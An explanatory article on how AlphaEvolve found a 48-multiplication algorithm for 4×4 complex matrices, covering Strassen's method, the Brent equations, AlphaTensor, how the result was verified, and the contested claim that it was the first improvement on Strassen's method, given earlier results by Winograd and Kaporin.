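# AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices

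## What does it mean to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, and what was known before?

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind in which large language models write and revise programs, and automatic tests select the ones worth developing further. In May 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. The usual comparison is Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which takes 49. The difference is trivial for a single pair of small matrices, but the same method works when each of the 16 entries is itself a large matrix, and again inside each of those, so the reduction compounds.

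A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product AB by multiplying the entries in a row of A by the matching entries in a column of B and adding the results. For 4×4 matrices, the entry in row i and column j is cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + aᵢ₃b₃ⱼ + aᵢ₄b₄ⱼ. Each of the 16 entries takes four multiplications, for a total of 64. For n×n matrices, the method takes n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions.

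### Why only multiplications count

The figure of 48 leaves out additions, as well as multiplications by fixed constants such as ½. This makes it a poor measure of the work when the matrix entries are single numbers, because today's chips take about as long to add as to multiply, as Bläser (2013) points out in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, a survey of the field. The count is more useful when the entries are themselves large matrices. For example, a 4,000×4,000 matrix can be divided into a 4×4 grid of 1,000×1,000 blocks. Adding two blocks takes a million additions of numbers, while multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions, so multiplying blocks accounts for almost all the work.

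An algorithm can be applied recursively to matrix blocks only if it never swaps a factor from A with a factor from B, because PQ and QP usually differ when P and Q are matrices. A bilinear algorithm meets this condition by construction. It multiplies combinations of entries of A by combinations of entries of B, in that order, and then adds up the products with fixed coefficients to get the entries of AB. Each of these products counts as one "scalar multiplication". Commutative algorithms, which rely on ab = ba for the entries, can use fewer multiplications but cannot be applied recursively.

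In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, a commenter objected that the term "scalar multiplications" misleadingly suggests a gain on matrices of plain numbers. The coefficients in AlphaEvolve's algorithm are 0, ±½, ±i/2 and ±(1 ± i)/2. Doubling them all removes the halves, but then each of the 16 output entries needs a final multiplication by ⅛. This brings the total back to the standard method's 64 multiplications, with far more additions. Scaling by ⅛ takes little work on binary hardware, so this count slightly overstates the work, but the algorithm's gain is still in large matrices.

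### Strassen's seven products

The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications for 2×2 matrices. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, a paper of three pages, did it with seven:

```
m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇        c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
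c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄                  c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆
```

Take the least obvious entry, c₁₁. Multiplied out, its four parts are

```
 m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
 m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
−m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
 m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂
```

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, the schoolbook value. The check never reverses the order of an a and a b, so the entries can be matrix blocks.

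A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven scalar multiplications, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49. Applied recursively, the method multiplies n×n matrices, where n = 2ᵏ, with 7ᵏ = n^(log₂7) ≈ n^2.8074 multiplications, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. The power of n is called the method's exponent, and ω is the lowest exponent that any method can approach.

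A 4×4 algorithm with R multiplications can likewise call itself on blocks a quarter the size. For n = 4ᵏ it takes Rᵏ multiplications, so its exponent is log₄R. With R = 49 that is the same 2.8074 as before, and with R = 48 it is 2.7925. For n = 256, which is 4⁴, recursion down to single entries gives these counts:

| Method | Multiplications, 4×4 | Exponent | Multiplications, 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
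| Schoolbook | 64 | 3 | 16,777,216 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 2.8074 | 5,764,801 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.7925 | 5,308,416 |

Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 reduces the count by 2%. Over four levels of recursion, the reduction grows to about 8%, and it keeps growing with the matrix size n.

The table counts only multiplications, but additions still add substantially to the total at n = 256. Strassen's method, carried down to single entries, needs 6(7⁸ − 4⁸) additions by Bläser's formula, or about 34.2 million, while the schoolbook method needs 16.7 million. This brings Strassen's method to 40.0 million operations in total, more than the schoolbook method's 33.5 million. Stopping the recursion early avoids this problem. Strassen switched to the schoolbook method at blocks of order between 17 and 32, and so proved an upper bound of 4.7 times n to the power log₂7 on the total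 number of operations, which is about 27.1 million at n = 256.

### Decompositions, rank and the Brent equations

Three small tables of coefficients specify each product in a bilinear algorithm. Call them U, V and W: U holds the coefficients of the entries of A, V those of the entries of B, and W the coefficients with which the product enters each entry of the result. For Strassen's m₃, U has a 1 in the top left corner, V has a 1 in the top right and a −1 in the bottom right, and W has a 1 in each of the two right-hand places, because m₃ enters c₁₂ and c₂₂. The full list of triples, one for each multiplication, is a decomposition. (The object it decomposes is the matrix multiplication tensor, a three-dimensional array of 0s and 1s that records which aᵢⱼbₖₗ belongs in which entry of the product.)

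The rank is the smallest number of triples in any decomposition over a given number system. For 2×2 matrices it is exactly 7. Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019), in *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices*, credit Shmuel Winograd with proving in 1971 that 6 multiplications are too few. For 3×3 matrices the rank is known only to lie between 19 and 23. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in a collection of unsolved problems, gives 48 as the best known upper bound, but nobody has shown that 48 is the minimum.

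To find out whether a list of triples is correct, one multiplies everything out and compares coefficients, as in the check of c₁₁. Write uₛ(i,j), vₛ(k,l) and wₛ(p,q) for the coefficients in the s-th triple. The list is correct exactly when, for every choice of an entry aᵢⱼ, an entry bₖₗ and an output entry c with position (p,q),

```
Σₛ uₛ(i,j) · vₛ(k,l) · wₛ(p,q)  =  1   if j = k, i = p and l = q
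                                   0   otherwise
```

These are the Brent equations, which Richard Brent wrote down in 1970. In the 4×4 case there are 16 choices for each of the three entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations. Of these, 64 (one for each schoolbook product) have 1 on the right-hand side, and the other 4,032 have 0. Each triple has 3 × 16 = 48 coefficients, so an algorithm with 48 multiplications has 48 × 48 = 2,304 unknowns.

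Checking a proposed solution takes only routine arithmetic, but finding one is hard because every term is a product of three unknowns. Even for 3×3 matrices, with 729 equations in 621 unknowns, Heule and colleagues estimate that the general algebraic method would take "an absurd amount of computation time". Julian Laderman, who found the 23-multiplication solution in 1976, wrote that he had solved the equations by hand and would explain how in a later paper, but apparently he never wrote it.

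One solution yields infinitely many others. Take any three invertible matrices X, Y and Z, and note that

```
AB = X⁻¹ · (X A Y⁻¹)(Y B Z⁻¹) · Z
```

because Y⁻¹Y cancels in the middle and X and Z cancel at the ends. So one may apply an algorithm to XAY⁻¹ and YBZ⁻¹ instead of A and B, and undo the change afterwards. The entries of XAY⁻¹ are combinations of entries of A, and likewise for B, so X, Y and Z simply disappear into the coefficients. The result is a new list of triples of the same length. Two algorithms related in this way are equivalent, and many authors also count as equivalent those that differ by exchanging the roles of U, V and W.

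Equivalent algorithms can look very different. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) applies a change of basis to Strassen's seven products, with an X that contains the imaginary unit i. The resulting algorithm has i in most of its products, but it is still Strassen's algorithm in another basis. To tell different algorithms apart, one can count how many of the matrices U, V and W have each rank, in the ordinary sense of linear algebra, because a change of basis doesn't change these ranks. If the counts differ, the algorithms are not equivalent. If they agree, it takes a longer calculation to determine whether the algorithms are equivalent.

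Which algorithms work depends on the number system. An algorithm with integer coefficients works in all of them. One that contains ½ works for rational, real and complex numbers, but not in characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and no element is half of 1. One that contains i needs complex numbers. It still multiplies real matrices correctly, but its intermediate values may be complex. The rank can therefore differ between number systems. No one knows whether it does for 4×4 matrices, but in 2022 the best known counts for different systems began to differ.

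### AlphaTensor and the 47 multiplications modulo 2

AlphaTensor was DeepMind's earlier attempt on the same problem, described in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2022). It treats the search as a single-player game. The board is a 16×16×16 array that holds the right-hand sides of the 4,096 Brent equations. In each move, the player chooses a triple U, V, W and subtracts the corresponding product of coefficients from each cell. The game ends when every cell is zero, and the moves then form a correct decomposition with one multiplication per move. The player loses one point per move. A player who reaches the move limit also loses points equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining array.

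In most of the interesting cases, a player has more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor built on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for those games. A neural network proposes promising moves, and a tree search looks ahead from them. Because decomposing a given array is hard, the researchers created training examples by working backwards, multiplying out random triples to produce five million arrays with known decompositions. They also had the program play in about 100,000 randomly chosen bases at once, since a solution in any of them can be converted back to the original basis. Training took about a week.

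For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, AlphaTensor found an algorithm with 47 multiplications. Its exponent is log₄47, or about 2.777. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 non-equivalent algorithms that use 49. Previously, the only known one was Strassen's method applied twice.

The answer from two mathematicians in Linz came the same month. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times 5}$* (the letters are the initials of the thirteen *Nature* authors), presented another 47-multiplication algorithm for characteristic 2, not equivalent to DeepMind's. They also cut the count for 5×5 matrices in characteristic 2 from AlphaTensor's 96 to 95. Their method involved no machine learning. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*,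 describe it as a random walk from one correct algorithm to the next. If two products p·q and p·q′ share a factor p and enter the result with coefficients W and W′, then

```
p·q·W + p·q′·W′  =  p·(q + q′)·W + p·q′·(W′ − W)
```

so one may replace the pair on the left with the pair on the right. Such a "flip" keeps the number of products the same, but now and then it leads to an algorithm in which two products merge and the count falls by one. Starting from the schoolbook method with its 64 products, the walk got down to 47. For 5×5 matrices it started from AlphaTensor's algorithm and improved on it within seconds.

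Neither of these algorithms works for ordinary numbers. Modulo 2, the Brent equations only require a sum to be even where it should be 0 and odd where it should be 1. Signs also make no difference, because −1 and 1 are equal modulo 2. In Strassen's method, for example, the term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels in c₁₁ because m₁ contributes +1 and m₅ contributes −1. Modulo 2, two contributions of +1 would also cancel. In ordinary arithmetic they add up to 2, so the equation fails unless the correct signs can be restored.

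Mathematicians try to do this by Hensel lifting, which turns a solution modulo 2 into one modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. They first replace each coefficient u with u + 2x, where x is an unknown bit, and substitute the result into the Brent equations. Every term with two or more of the new unknowns has a factor of 4 and vanishes modulo 4, leaving linear equations for the bits, which a computer can solve. After enough rounds, they look for fractions that match the remainders and test them in the original equations. If the linear system has no solution at some step, the current solution cannot be lifted further.

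Kauers and Moosbauer collected more than 100,000 algorithms with 47 multiplications, and none of them could be lifted even the first step, from modulo 2 to modulo 4. Lifting usually works for small matrices. Heule and colleagues found some 13,000 new 23-multiplication algorithms for 3×3 matrices modulo 2, and nearly all of them could be lifted. Larger formats are more like the 4×4 case. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) reports that none of the algorithms found with 74 or 75 multiplications modulo 2 can be lifted, but some with 76 can.

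The failed lifts show that these particular algorithms are limited to characteristic 2, but they do not prove that multiplying matrices of ordinary numbers takes more than 47 multiplications. Each failure rules out only whole-number algorithms that reduce to that particular solution modulo 2. An algorithm with ½ among its coefficients cannot be reduced modulo 2, so the test cannot rule it out. AlphaTensor's search was also limited, because it drew its coefficients from a list fixed in advance, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that it could therefore miss efficient algorithms. The list did not include ½ or i/2, which are among the coefficients of AlphaEvolve's algorithm.

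## How did AlphaEvolve find the algorithm, and how was it checked?

The language models in AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches numerically for decompositions, and one of the rewritten versions found the 48 products. In *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper behind the May 2025 announcement, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a user can have the system work on a solution directly, on a function that constructs one, or on a search program. They suspect that constructor functions suit problems with highly symmetric solutions and that search programs do better on problems without such symmetry. They chose a search program for matrix multiplication.

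### The starting program

The researchers began with a standard method, gradient descent. The number of products is fixed in advance, say at 48, and the program fills the 2,304 coefficients in U, V and W with random numbers. These violate most of the Brent equations, and the program measures by how much:

```
L  =  Σ | Σₛ uₛ(i,j) · vₛ(k,l) · wₛ(p,q) − t |²
```

Here t is the right-hand side of an equation, either 1 or 0, and the outer sum runs over all 4,096 equations. L is zero exactly when the list of triples is a correct algorithm. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which small changes to the coefficients reduce L fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Engineers train neural networks the same way.

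L often stops falling before it reaches zero, and the program has to start again from new random numbers. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports 400 runs of gradient training with 48 products and real coefficients, none of which reached a solution, although solutions exist. That setup differs from DeepMind's, so the result gives only a rough idea of the difficulty.

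A very small L is not enough either. A. V. Smirnov showed that 46 products can approximate the product of two 4×4 matrices as closely as one likes, but the coefficients grow as the error shrinks. Nobody has turned these approximations into an exact algorithm with 46 products. A search that only minimizes L can therefore drift towards ever larger coefficients without finding an exact algorithm.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), calls the starting program a "minimal code skeleton". The program was short but complete as an optimizer, with random initialization, the error measure L and a widely used update rule called Adam. The lines that AlphaEvolve later replaced show that the program already worked with complex numbers, so the researchers, not AlphaEvolve, chose to search among them.

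### The evolutionary loop

The researchers put markers around the parts of the file that the language models may change. They also write an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background material that the user has supplied.
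3. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro, two of Google's language models at the time, proposes edits. Each edit quotes a stretch of the parent's code and gives a replacement for it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program with the evaluation function.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

Flash is faster, so it produces more candidates, while Pro occasionally produces better ones. The models also generate changes to the prompt's instructions, which evolve in a separate database. When choosing parent programs, AlphaEvolve balances performance against variety, because a search that builds only on the best program so far may miss better approaches.

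AlphaTensor used a neural network trained specifically for matrix multiplication, which chose products one at a time, with coefficients from a fixed list. AlphaEvolve used general language models to evolve a program that adjusts the coefficients of all 48 products at once. Those coefficients can take any complex value until the final rounding.

### From approximate numbers to exact coefficients

To score a candidate program, the researchers ran it on a chosen set of matrix sizes, with several random starts for each. They recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached at each size and the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction shows improvements that the lowest number misses, such as when one program reaches 49 multiplications in one start out of a hundred and its successor does so in ten.

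Gradient descent produces numbers such as 0.4998 − 0.0003i, so the evaluation rounds each coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, here ½, to make the algorithm exact. The researchers also prompted the language models to write programs that favour solutions close to whole numbers.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies the same approach to the exponent ω. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program that runs in about five hours on a single GPU. The researchers then rounded the result to fractions and recomputed the bound on ω in exact arithmetic.

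### What the language models changed

The white paper prints the changes AlphaEvolve made to turn the starting program into the one that found the 48-multiplication algorithm. AlphaEvolve made these changes over 15 mutations, or rounds of editing, and the program became 150 lines longer.

Some of the edits are small. The evolved program replaces Adam with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the coefficients slightly at each step, and multiplies the scale of the random starting values by 0.2. The line that sets this scale has two comments above it, one recommending a smaller scale and the other a slightly larger one, presumably because they come from different mutations.

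Other new code runs after every step. It adds random noise to the coefficients, most of it early in the run, which can help the search escape a dead end. If a coefficient's real or imaginary part exceeds a threshold, the code also cuts the excess to a tenth of its size. The threshold rises and falls in cycles of 2,000 steps.

The largest changes are to the error measure. The evolved program adds a penalty for coefficients that are far from integers or half-integers. The weight of this penalty starts at zero and grows during the run, so the search can first approach a solution and then move the coefficients toward those values. A second penalty discourages large coefficients. The program also adds a little noise to the target values, so the target is never exactly the same twice.

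One addition, a "hallucination loss", replaces random coefficients with noise, which according to its comment is meant to encourage exploration. But the printed code does this after computing the products, so the replacement does not affect the main error. It only exempts a random share of the coefficients from the two penalties at each step. The rounding penalty also still penalizes ½ for not being an integer, even though every nonzero coefficient in the final algorithm contains a half. Such quirks can survive because the evaluation scores what a program finds rather than its code.

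The starting program chose two settings at random for each run: the initial scale and the learning rate, which controls the step size. The evolved program chose thirteen at random, including the strength of each kind of noise and penalty.

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve introduced "several original ideas". Most of the techniques, such as weight decay, added noise and cyclical schedules, are standard in neural network training, but their combination and its success on this problem seem to be new.

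### Human work and computing time

The researchers chose the problem, the method of gradient descent, complex numbers, the matrix sizes, the scoring and the rounding rule. They also asked for near-integer solutions, so the idea behind the rounding penalty was partly theirs. The language models proposed how to implement the penalty, as well as the other changes to the optimizer, the starting values, the error measure and the settings. The evolved program then found the coefficients. For some matrix sizes, the researchers added more of their own ideas to the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from the simple version.

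How much human effort this took is unclear. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its experiments on about 50 other mathematical problems in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Neither figure is specific to matrix multiplication.

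The white paper describes the computing effort only in general terms. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of the same kind, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can also feasibly use roughly 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. At that rate, a thousand full evaluations would take 100,000 compute-hours, but AlphaEvolve can test programs on easier cases first and drop the weak ones.

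Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the system has many adjustable settings, and that finding good ones may take a lot of experience and experimentation. Davis asked DeepMind to publish the human time, the computing resources and the number of attempts with different settings, for its failures as well as its successes. Outsiders cannot find this out by repeating the search, because DeepMind's repository, *alphaevolve results*, contains the discoveries and the code to verify them, but not the code to run AlphaEvolve. Independent imitations such as OpenEvolve exist, but *TurboEvolve* (2026), which reran several such systems at matched cost, had to rely on published figures for AlphaEvolve itself.

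### Results for other matrix sizes

The researchers tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known number of multiplications in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and fell short in two. The 14 improvements were:

| Matrices | Before | AlphaEvolve | Matrices | Before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 | 3×5 by 5×6 | 70 | 68 |
| 2×4 by 4×7 | 46 | 45 | 3×5 by 5×7 | 82 | 80 |
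| 2×4 by 4×8 | 52 | 51 | 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 48 | 47 | 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 | 4×4 by 4×7 | 87 | 85 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 | 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 75 | 74 | 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |

The 96-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 by 4×8 matrices follows directly from the 48-multiplication one, because a 4×8 matrix splits into two 4×4 halves and the algorithm can be used once for each. For 4×5 by 5×6, *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* reached 90 multiplications at about the same time without AlphaEvolve. Only three of the 14 algorithms use complex numbers: those for 4×4 by 4×4, 4×4 by 4×8 and 3×4 by 4×7.

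The two failures were among the larger sizes. For 4×4 by 4×9, AlphaEvolve's algorithm used 108 multiplications, while a known one used 104. For 6×6 by 6×6, it used 156, compared with a known 153. Beyond 5×5 matrices, the evolved programs often ran out of memory when the researchers tried 1,000 random starts on single-GPU machines. Other mathematicians soon used several of AlphaEvolve's successful algorithms as starting points in a search for better ones at neighbouring sizes, described in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025).

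### Which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered

To find out which components contributed to the results, Novikov and colleagues ran five weakened versions of AlphaEvolve on the matrix multiplication task:

- Without evolution, the language models received the original program every time and could not build on earlier improvements.
- Without full-file evolution, they could change only the error measure.
- In another version, a single small language model did all the work.
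- Another left out the explicit background material in the prompt.
- The last one kept the prompt's instructions from evolving.

The researchers report that each component brought a significant improvement. Although the error measure had changed more than any other part of the program, the improvement from full-file evolution indicates that the changes to the optimizer and the settings mattered too.

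It is hard to say how much each removal hurt performance, because the white paper shows the results as curves of a combined score, averaged over all the matrix sizes in the test, and does not give the number of multiplications. So it is unclear whether a weakened version would still have found the 48-multiplication algorithm. The researchers also did not test how far a human expert could have got by improving the starting program with the same amount of computing.

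### The exact check

None of these gaps in the account of the search affects the correctness of the algorithm. DeepMind published all the coefficients, and anyone can substitute them into the Brent equations. Since every coefficient is a multiple of ½ in both its real and imaginary parts, doubling them all leaves only whole numbers and whole multiples of i. Each term is a product of three coefficients, so it becomes eight times as large, and the equations turn into

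```
Σₛ 2uₛ(i,j) · 2vₛ(k,l) · 2wₛ(p,q)  =  8   if j = k, i = p and l = q
                                      0   otherwise
```

Each of the 4,096 equations has 48 terms, so checking them all means computing and adding up 196,608 small products. A computer does this almost instantly and with no rounding error.

Outsiders confirmed the result within about a week. Xu (2025) reported a check on 21 May 2025 in *AlphaEvolve Matmul Verification*, a thread on the forum of the proof assistant Lean. Instead of using the Brent equations, he built on another outsider's code to write out the whole algorithm as formulas in the entries of A and B. The algebra program SymPy expanded the formulas, and the result matched the ordinary matrix product. Xu also tried to prove this in Lean but got stuck on a limitation of its routine for simplifying such expressions, which did not use the rule i² = −1. The SymPy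 check had already covered the same formulas.

Dumas and colleagues further confirmed the algorithm in June by applying an exact change of basis to the published coefficients, which produced a 48-multiplication algorithm without complex numbers. An invertible change of basis cannot make an incorrect algorithm correct, so the original must be correct too.

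## Was it the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years?

The claim is wrong as most people heard it, though a narrower claim about real and rational numbers is correct. In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. A Russian journal published a bilinear algorithm for complex matrices, also with 48 multiplications, in 2024, a year before AlphaEvolve's.

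### What DeepMind claimed

In the abstract of the white paper, Novikov and colleagues call the algorithm "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". The setting is multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices, and the improvement is in the number of scalar multiplications. The blog post of 14 May 2025 has the same qualifier.

The body of the white paper makes a stronger claim. In the version of 14 May, Novikov and colleagues wrote that finding an algorithm with "fewer than 49 multiplications over any field with characteristic 0" had been an open problem for 56 years. (Fields with characteristic 0, in which repeatedly adding 1 never gives 0, include the rational, real and complex numbers.) In the version of 16 May, they changed the phrase to "rank less than 49", which narrowed the claim because rank concerns only bilinear algorithms. They acknowledged in a footnote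 to that version that other algorithms use fewer than 49 multiplications but cannot be applied recursively.

Even the revised sentence is ambiguous, because "any field" can mean "at least one field" or "every field". AlphaEvolve's algorithm contains i, so as published it did not settle the question for the rational numbers. The next sentence is more precise: AlphaEvolve is the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices.

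Most of these qualifications got lost as the news spread. The first post in *New 4x4 algorithm found* announced a new algorithm for 4×4 matrices that would "save the industry billions", though another user said this was probably an overstatement. Almost a year later, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) still presented AlphaEvolve's algorithm as the first rank-48 algorithm over both the complex and the real numbers, after attempts by "countless mathematicians without success".

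### Winograd's 48 multiplications for ordinary numbers

Winograd's method pairs up the terms of each entry of the product. For 4×4 matrices it works like this:

```
pᵢ  = aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ + aᵢ₃aᵢ₄                     4 rows × 2     =  8
qⱼ  = b₁ⱼb₂ⱼ + b₃ⱼb₄ⱼ                     4 columns × 2  =  8

cᵢⱼ = (aᵢ₁ + b₂ⱼ)(aᵢ₂ + b₁ⱼ)
    + (aᵢ₃ + b₄ⱼ)(aᵢ₄ + b₃ⱼ) − pᵢ − qⱼ    16 entries × 2 = 32
```

The total is 8 + 8 + 32 = 48. The saving comes from reuse, since each pᵢ serves a whole row of the result and each qⱼ a whole column. To see why the method is correct, multiply out the first bracketed product:

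```
(aᵢ₁ + b₂ⱼ)(aᵢ₂ + b₁ⱼ)  =  aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ + aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + b₂ⱼaᵢ₂ + b₂ⱼb₁ⱼ
```

Subtracting pᵢ removes the first term and subtracting qⱼ removes the last. The two middle terms should add up to aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ, but the second is b₂ⱼaᵢ₂ instead of aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ. These products are equal for numbers but usually differ for matrix blocks, so the method gives the wrong result on blocks and cannot be used recursively.

Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970. His improvement uses a second product with minus signs. Write s for the product above and t for (aᵢ₁ − b₂ⱼ)(aᵢ₂ − b₁ⱼ). Then, for numbers,

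```
s − t = 2(aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ)        the part of cᵢⱼ that is wanted
s + t = 2(aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ + b₁ⱼb₂ⱼ)        the correction for row i and column j
```

Only the seven entries in the first row and first column of the result require both products. The corrections for the other nine entries follow by addition and subtraction, so each of those requires only one product. This makes 7 × 2 + 9 = 23 products for the first pair of terms and another 23 for the second pair, or 46 in total. Waksman's method divides by 2, so it does not work in characteristic 2. Andreas Rosowski removed the division in 2019 and kept the count at 46.

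DeepMind's sentence of 14 May was therefore false if "multiplications" has its everyday meaning. Winograd's and Waksman's methods also work for complex matrices, because complex numbers satisfy ab = ba. So even the abstract is correct only if "scalar multiplications" refers to bilinear algorithms, a restriction many readers could not have known about.

The defence is that a bilinear algorithm can be applied recursively to blocks of a matrix, while these methods cannot. On 16×16 matrices, Winograd's method and two levels of AlphaEvolve's algorithm both need 2,304 multiplications. On 256×256 matrices, Winograd's method needs 8,454,144 and AlphaEvolve's algorithm needs 5,308,416. Winograd's method never gets below half the schoolbook count, so its exponent remains 3. It can still help at the bottom of a recursion, where the blocks have shrunk to single numbers, if multiplying those numbers takes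 longer than adding them.

### Kaporin's algorithm of 2024

Among bilinear algorithms, 48 was not a record for every number system either, because AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications in characteristic 2 in 2022. For complex matrices, Kaporin (2024), in *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, reports a 4×4 algorithm with "48 bilinear multiplications". The journal received his manuscript on 12 March 2024, 14 months before DeepMind's announcement, and accepted it on 31 May.

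A day after submitting it, he sent a second paper to another journal, which accepted it in July. *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024) lists the 48-multiplication algorithm again, along with one that multiplies a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix with 32 multiplications, the same number as AlphaEvolve's. The 48-multiplication algorithm also gives a 96-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 by 4×8 matrices, so Kaporin's work had already matched three of the 14 improvements in the white paper for complex matrices.

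Kaporin used conventional numerical optimization, with no language model. Before the search, he used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to make the Brent equations several times smaller. For example, one can require the products to come in groups of three in which the matrices U, V and W trade places, so that each group has 48 unknown coefficients instead of 144. He solved the smaller system over the complex numbers with a nonlinear least-squares program, which minimizes the same kind of squared error as gradient descent but without computing derivatives.

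AlphaEvolve's search program imposed no symmetry, but the algorithm it found is symmetric. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists 64 changes of basis that only reorder the 48 products of the algorithm's rational version.

The evidence that Kaporin's algorithm is exact is less direct than the evidence for AlphaEvolve's. Kaporin cites his own 2024 verification of the algorithm, whose title describes it as "exact up to the floating point tolerance", meaning that the equations hold to within a computer's rounding error. A small error alone does not guarantee an exact solution, as Smirnov's approximations with 46 products show. But when a search reaches rounding error with coefficients of ordinary size, there is usually an exact solution close by. Later specialists have treated Kaporin's algorithm as genuine.

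Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) also showed, in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, that Kaporin's algorithm differs from AlphaEvolve's. They proved that no change of basis gives Kaporin's algorithm real coefficients. A change of basis does give AlphaEvolve's algorithm real coefficients, as in the rational version that Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found in June 2025. If the two algorithms were equivalent, Kaporin's could be converted to AlphaEvolve's and then to the rational version, which contradicts the proof. Exchanging the roles of U, V and W would not help, since it only rearranges the coefficients.

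AlphaEvolve therefore did not simply reproduce Kaporin's solution. The language models are also unlikely to have used his method, because the code changes that DeepMind published contain neither his symmetries nor his least-squares solver.

Few people seem to have noticed the earlier result, though Moran and colleagues cited it in February 2026. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Dumas and colleagues credit the 48-multiplication algorithm to AlphaEvolve but add in a footnote that a "previous similar result was also announced", apparently Kaporin's. The University of Lille catalogue still credits the algorithm only to AlphaEvolve, as does *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*. DeepMind does not appear to have responded publicly.

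### Growth for large matrices

The *Lectures* call AlphaEvolve's algorithm a new method "faster than the Strassen algorithm". It needs fewer multiplications than Strassen's for large enough matrices, but so do many older algorithms. In 1978, Victor Pan became the first to beat Strassen's exponent, with an algorithm for 70×70 matrices whose exponent is slightly higher than AlphaEvolve's. In 1982, he published an algorithm for 44×44 matrices with a lower exponent than AlphaEvolve's.

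Small blocks can give a lower exponent than Strassen's. In 2013, Smirnov found an algorithm that multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications. Nesting its three orientations gives an algorithm that multiplies two 54×54 matrices with 40³ = 64,000 multiplications, compared with 157,464 for the schoolbook method. Its exponent is log₅₄64,000, or about 2.774.

| Algorithm | Matrices | Multiplications | Exponent |
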